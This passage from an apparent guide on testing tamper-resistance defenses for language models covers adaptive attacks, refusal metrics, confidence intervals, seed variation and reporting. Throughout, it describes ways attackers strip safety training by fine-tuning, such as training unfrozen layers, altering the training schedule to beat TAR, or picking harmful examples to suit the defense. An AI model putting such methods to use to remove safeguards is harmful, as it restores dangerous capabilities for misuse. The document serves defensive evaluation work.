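Claims about open releases usually also limit how much computation the attacker can use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object to such artificial limits in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They write that a defense is no more robust than another because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Tamper resistance is meant to increase the resources an attack requires, so some limit is reasonable, but it has to be high enough that needing to exceed it would deter an attacker.

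### Checking that the attack works

If an attack fails on the undefended model, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works. Similarly, Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B because it refused only 16–18% of harmful prompts to begin with, leaving little refusal to remove. They also left 18 other runs out of their transition-depth estimates because the attacked model still refused more than 20% of the prompts. These exclusions are sensible, but a report should list them because the remaining results cover only successful attacks.

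Varying the number of harmful examples tests the attack as well as the defense. In image classification, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if an attack does not succeed more often when allowed larger changes to an image, or does not always succeed when allowed unlimited changes. By the same reasoning, if 100 harmful examples do less damage than 10, the tester should look for a fault in the attack before crediting the defense.

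The doses should also extend past what the defender expects. After filtering, the tutoring company's data might contain 2 to 12 harmful conversations. Testing only 5 would miss the point at which the Llama freeze fails, but testing 5, 10, 15 and 25 would probably cover it.

### Letting the attacker adapt

The standard for this step comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the stated rules.

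Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker, which makes misleading inputs harder to find but does not remove them. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially by approximating the gradients in other ways, while following the rules each paper set for attacks.

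By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defenses they studied. A common mistake in the developers' tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked against every defense. A fixed set of attacks, such as the one in TamperBench, is therefore a useful minimum but can't replace someone who studies the specific defense and tries to break it.

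TAR had a weakness much like the one from 2018. Qi and colleagues found that TAR produced very large gradients at the start of some attacks, which probably damaged the attacker's model. An attacker who changed only the training schedule avoided this and recovered the hidden knowledge far more reliably.

The obvious way to attack a defense that freezes a layer is to train the other layers. If the defense uses a penalty instead, an attacker can look for a harmful change that the penalty does not measure. The tester should also report failed attacks, so that readers can judge how hard the tester tried to break the defense.

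### Refusals and unsafe answers

Lee and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if its first 400 characters contain a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The text must also be reasonably predictable under the original model, which excludes most gibberish. For the harmful score, a separate model, Llama Guard, labels each pair of request and answer as safe or unsafe.

The two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these (92%) safe even though they contained no listed refusal phrase. For example, one model, asked for a program to steal a company's data, replied only that creating one "is highly illegal and unethical". The other 736 answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them unsafe, as might happen when a model apologizes and then gives the instructions.

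A defender who mainly wants to prevent harmful help should give more weight to the harmful score. The refusal rate is better for checking whether the model still behaves as its developer trained it to. The choice of measure can change whether a defense appears to work. When only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B was trainable, for example, freezing the other layers failed by the refusal rate but almost completely succeeded by the harmful score.

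Both measures can also be wrong. A model stuck repeating "I cannot" counts as refusing, and a model too damaged to answer coherently may get a low harmful score. The tester should read a sample of the answers, especially where the measures disagree, and check that the attacked model can still do ordinary tasks.

### Side effects

A defense can look successful because the test fails to detect knowledge the model still has or abilities it has lost. In the biology test, the first published TAR model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, the model scored above 45%.

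A corrected version no longer had this problem but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. A tester who used only the exam would have missed most of the damage. The model also helped more often with other kinds of harm. On one set of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

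For a fine-tuning service, the customer's own task is the most important test of ordinary performance. The harmless prompts should include some that resemble harmful ones, because a model that answers film-review questions normally may still refuse a student's question about poisons.

### Zero harmful answers in 100 prompts

If a defended model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers may still be above zero. The usual formula for the standard error is

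SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. With p = 0 the formula gives an error of zero, which would mean that 100 prompts had established the rate exactly.

If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 3%, the chance of it answering 100 harmful prompts safely in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. At 95% confidence, 100 safe answers out of 100 therefore rule out rates above roughly 3%, but not lower rates. A model with a 3% rate would give about 300 harmful answers to 10,000 harmful requests. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester needs about 300 prompts without a single harmful answer.

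Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For zero events in 100 trials, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the figure above because the interval is two-sided.

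These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request give less information than ten different requests, and even a large test on one kind of harm reveals little about another.

### Seeds and models

Testing with more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one trained model, but another training run may turn out differently. Qi and colleagues repeated three of TAR's original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original tests of Representation Noising had no randomness, and adding it was enough for some runs to defeat that defense too.

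An attack that works in one run out of five has about an even chance of failing three times in a row (0.8³ = 0.51). A tester would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The average and spread across runs are useful for measuring accidental damage, but the worst run matters most when an attacker can keep trying.

The report should also explain what changes between seeds. In most of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a new seed changed the harmful examples, the test prompts, the starting adapter and the training order, so the ranges combine several kinds of variation.

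Testing related models provides less evidence than testing the same number of unrelated ones. The six models in the freezing experiments come from only four pretrained families. If an effect were equally likely to go in either direction in each family, it would go in the predicted direction in all four by chance one time in 16.

### Measuring throughout the attack

Most tests measure a model only before and after fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead measure it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They multiply two scores at each point:

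TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve. The published values appear to be divided by the length of the attack, which makes them averages.

Two hypothetical models both stay at 0.6 in capability while their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.4, one between steps 0 and 100 and the other between steps 400 and 500. A test at the end gives them the same score, but their TRIs are 0.26 and 0.40, respectively.

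The published scores for eleven models ranged from 0.145 to 0.358. TAR came last because its capability had collapsed. A Llama-3-8B model hardened by another method scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. That difference is too small to attribute to the defense, since the base models differ and changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

The curves are more useful than the single score. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so the final model could look safer than an earlier one. An attacker can save the model at any step and keep the most harmful version, so the tester should report the worst point on the curve as well as the average. A defense meant to preserve refusals would need a safety score based on answers to harmful requests instead of biology questions.

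### What to report

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reported that public disclosures at the time did not suggest that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do once someone had removed the safeguards. Open releases need more demanding reporting because developers cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded.

| Item | Fine-tuning service | Open release |
|---|---|---|
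| Attacker's powers | Choosing data, questioning the model, repeating jobs | Changing any weight, internal state, prompt or code |
| Undefended model | Result of the same attack, with any excluded runs | The same, for every type of attack |
| Breaking point | Number and share of harmful examples | Training steps, cost and expertise |
| Control | Matched freeze or equally strong penalty | Ordinary safety training of similar length |
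| Adaptive attack | Data chosen with knowledge of the defense | New training methods, edits without training, removal of locked parts |
| Harm | Refusal rate and harmful score | The same, plus dangerous knowledge and the attacked model's remaining abilities |
| Cost of the defense | Customer's task and refusals of harmless prompts | General abilities, refusals of harmless prompts and ease of legitimate fine-tuning |
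| Uncertainty | Number of prompts, and results for every seed and model | The same, plus the worst run and the worst point during the attack |
| Monitoring | What the provider will watch, and how often it misses failures | Little or none on copies that other people run |
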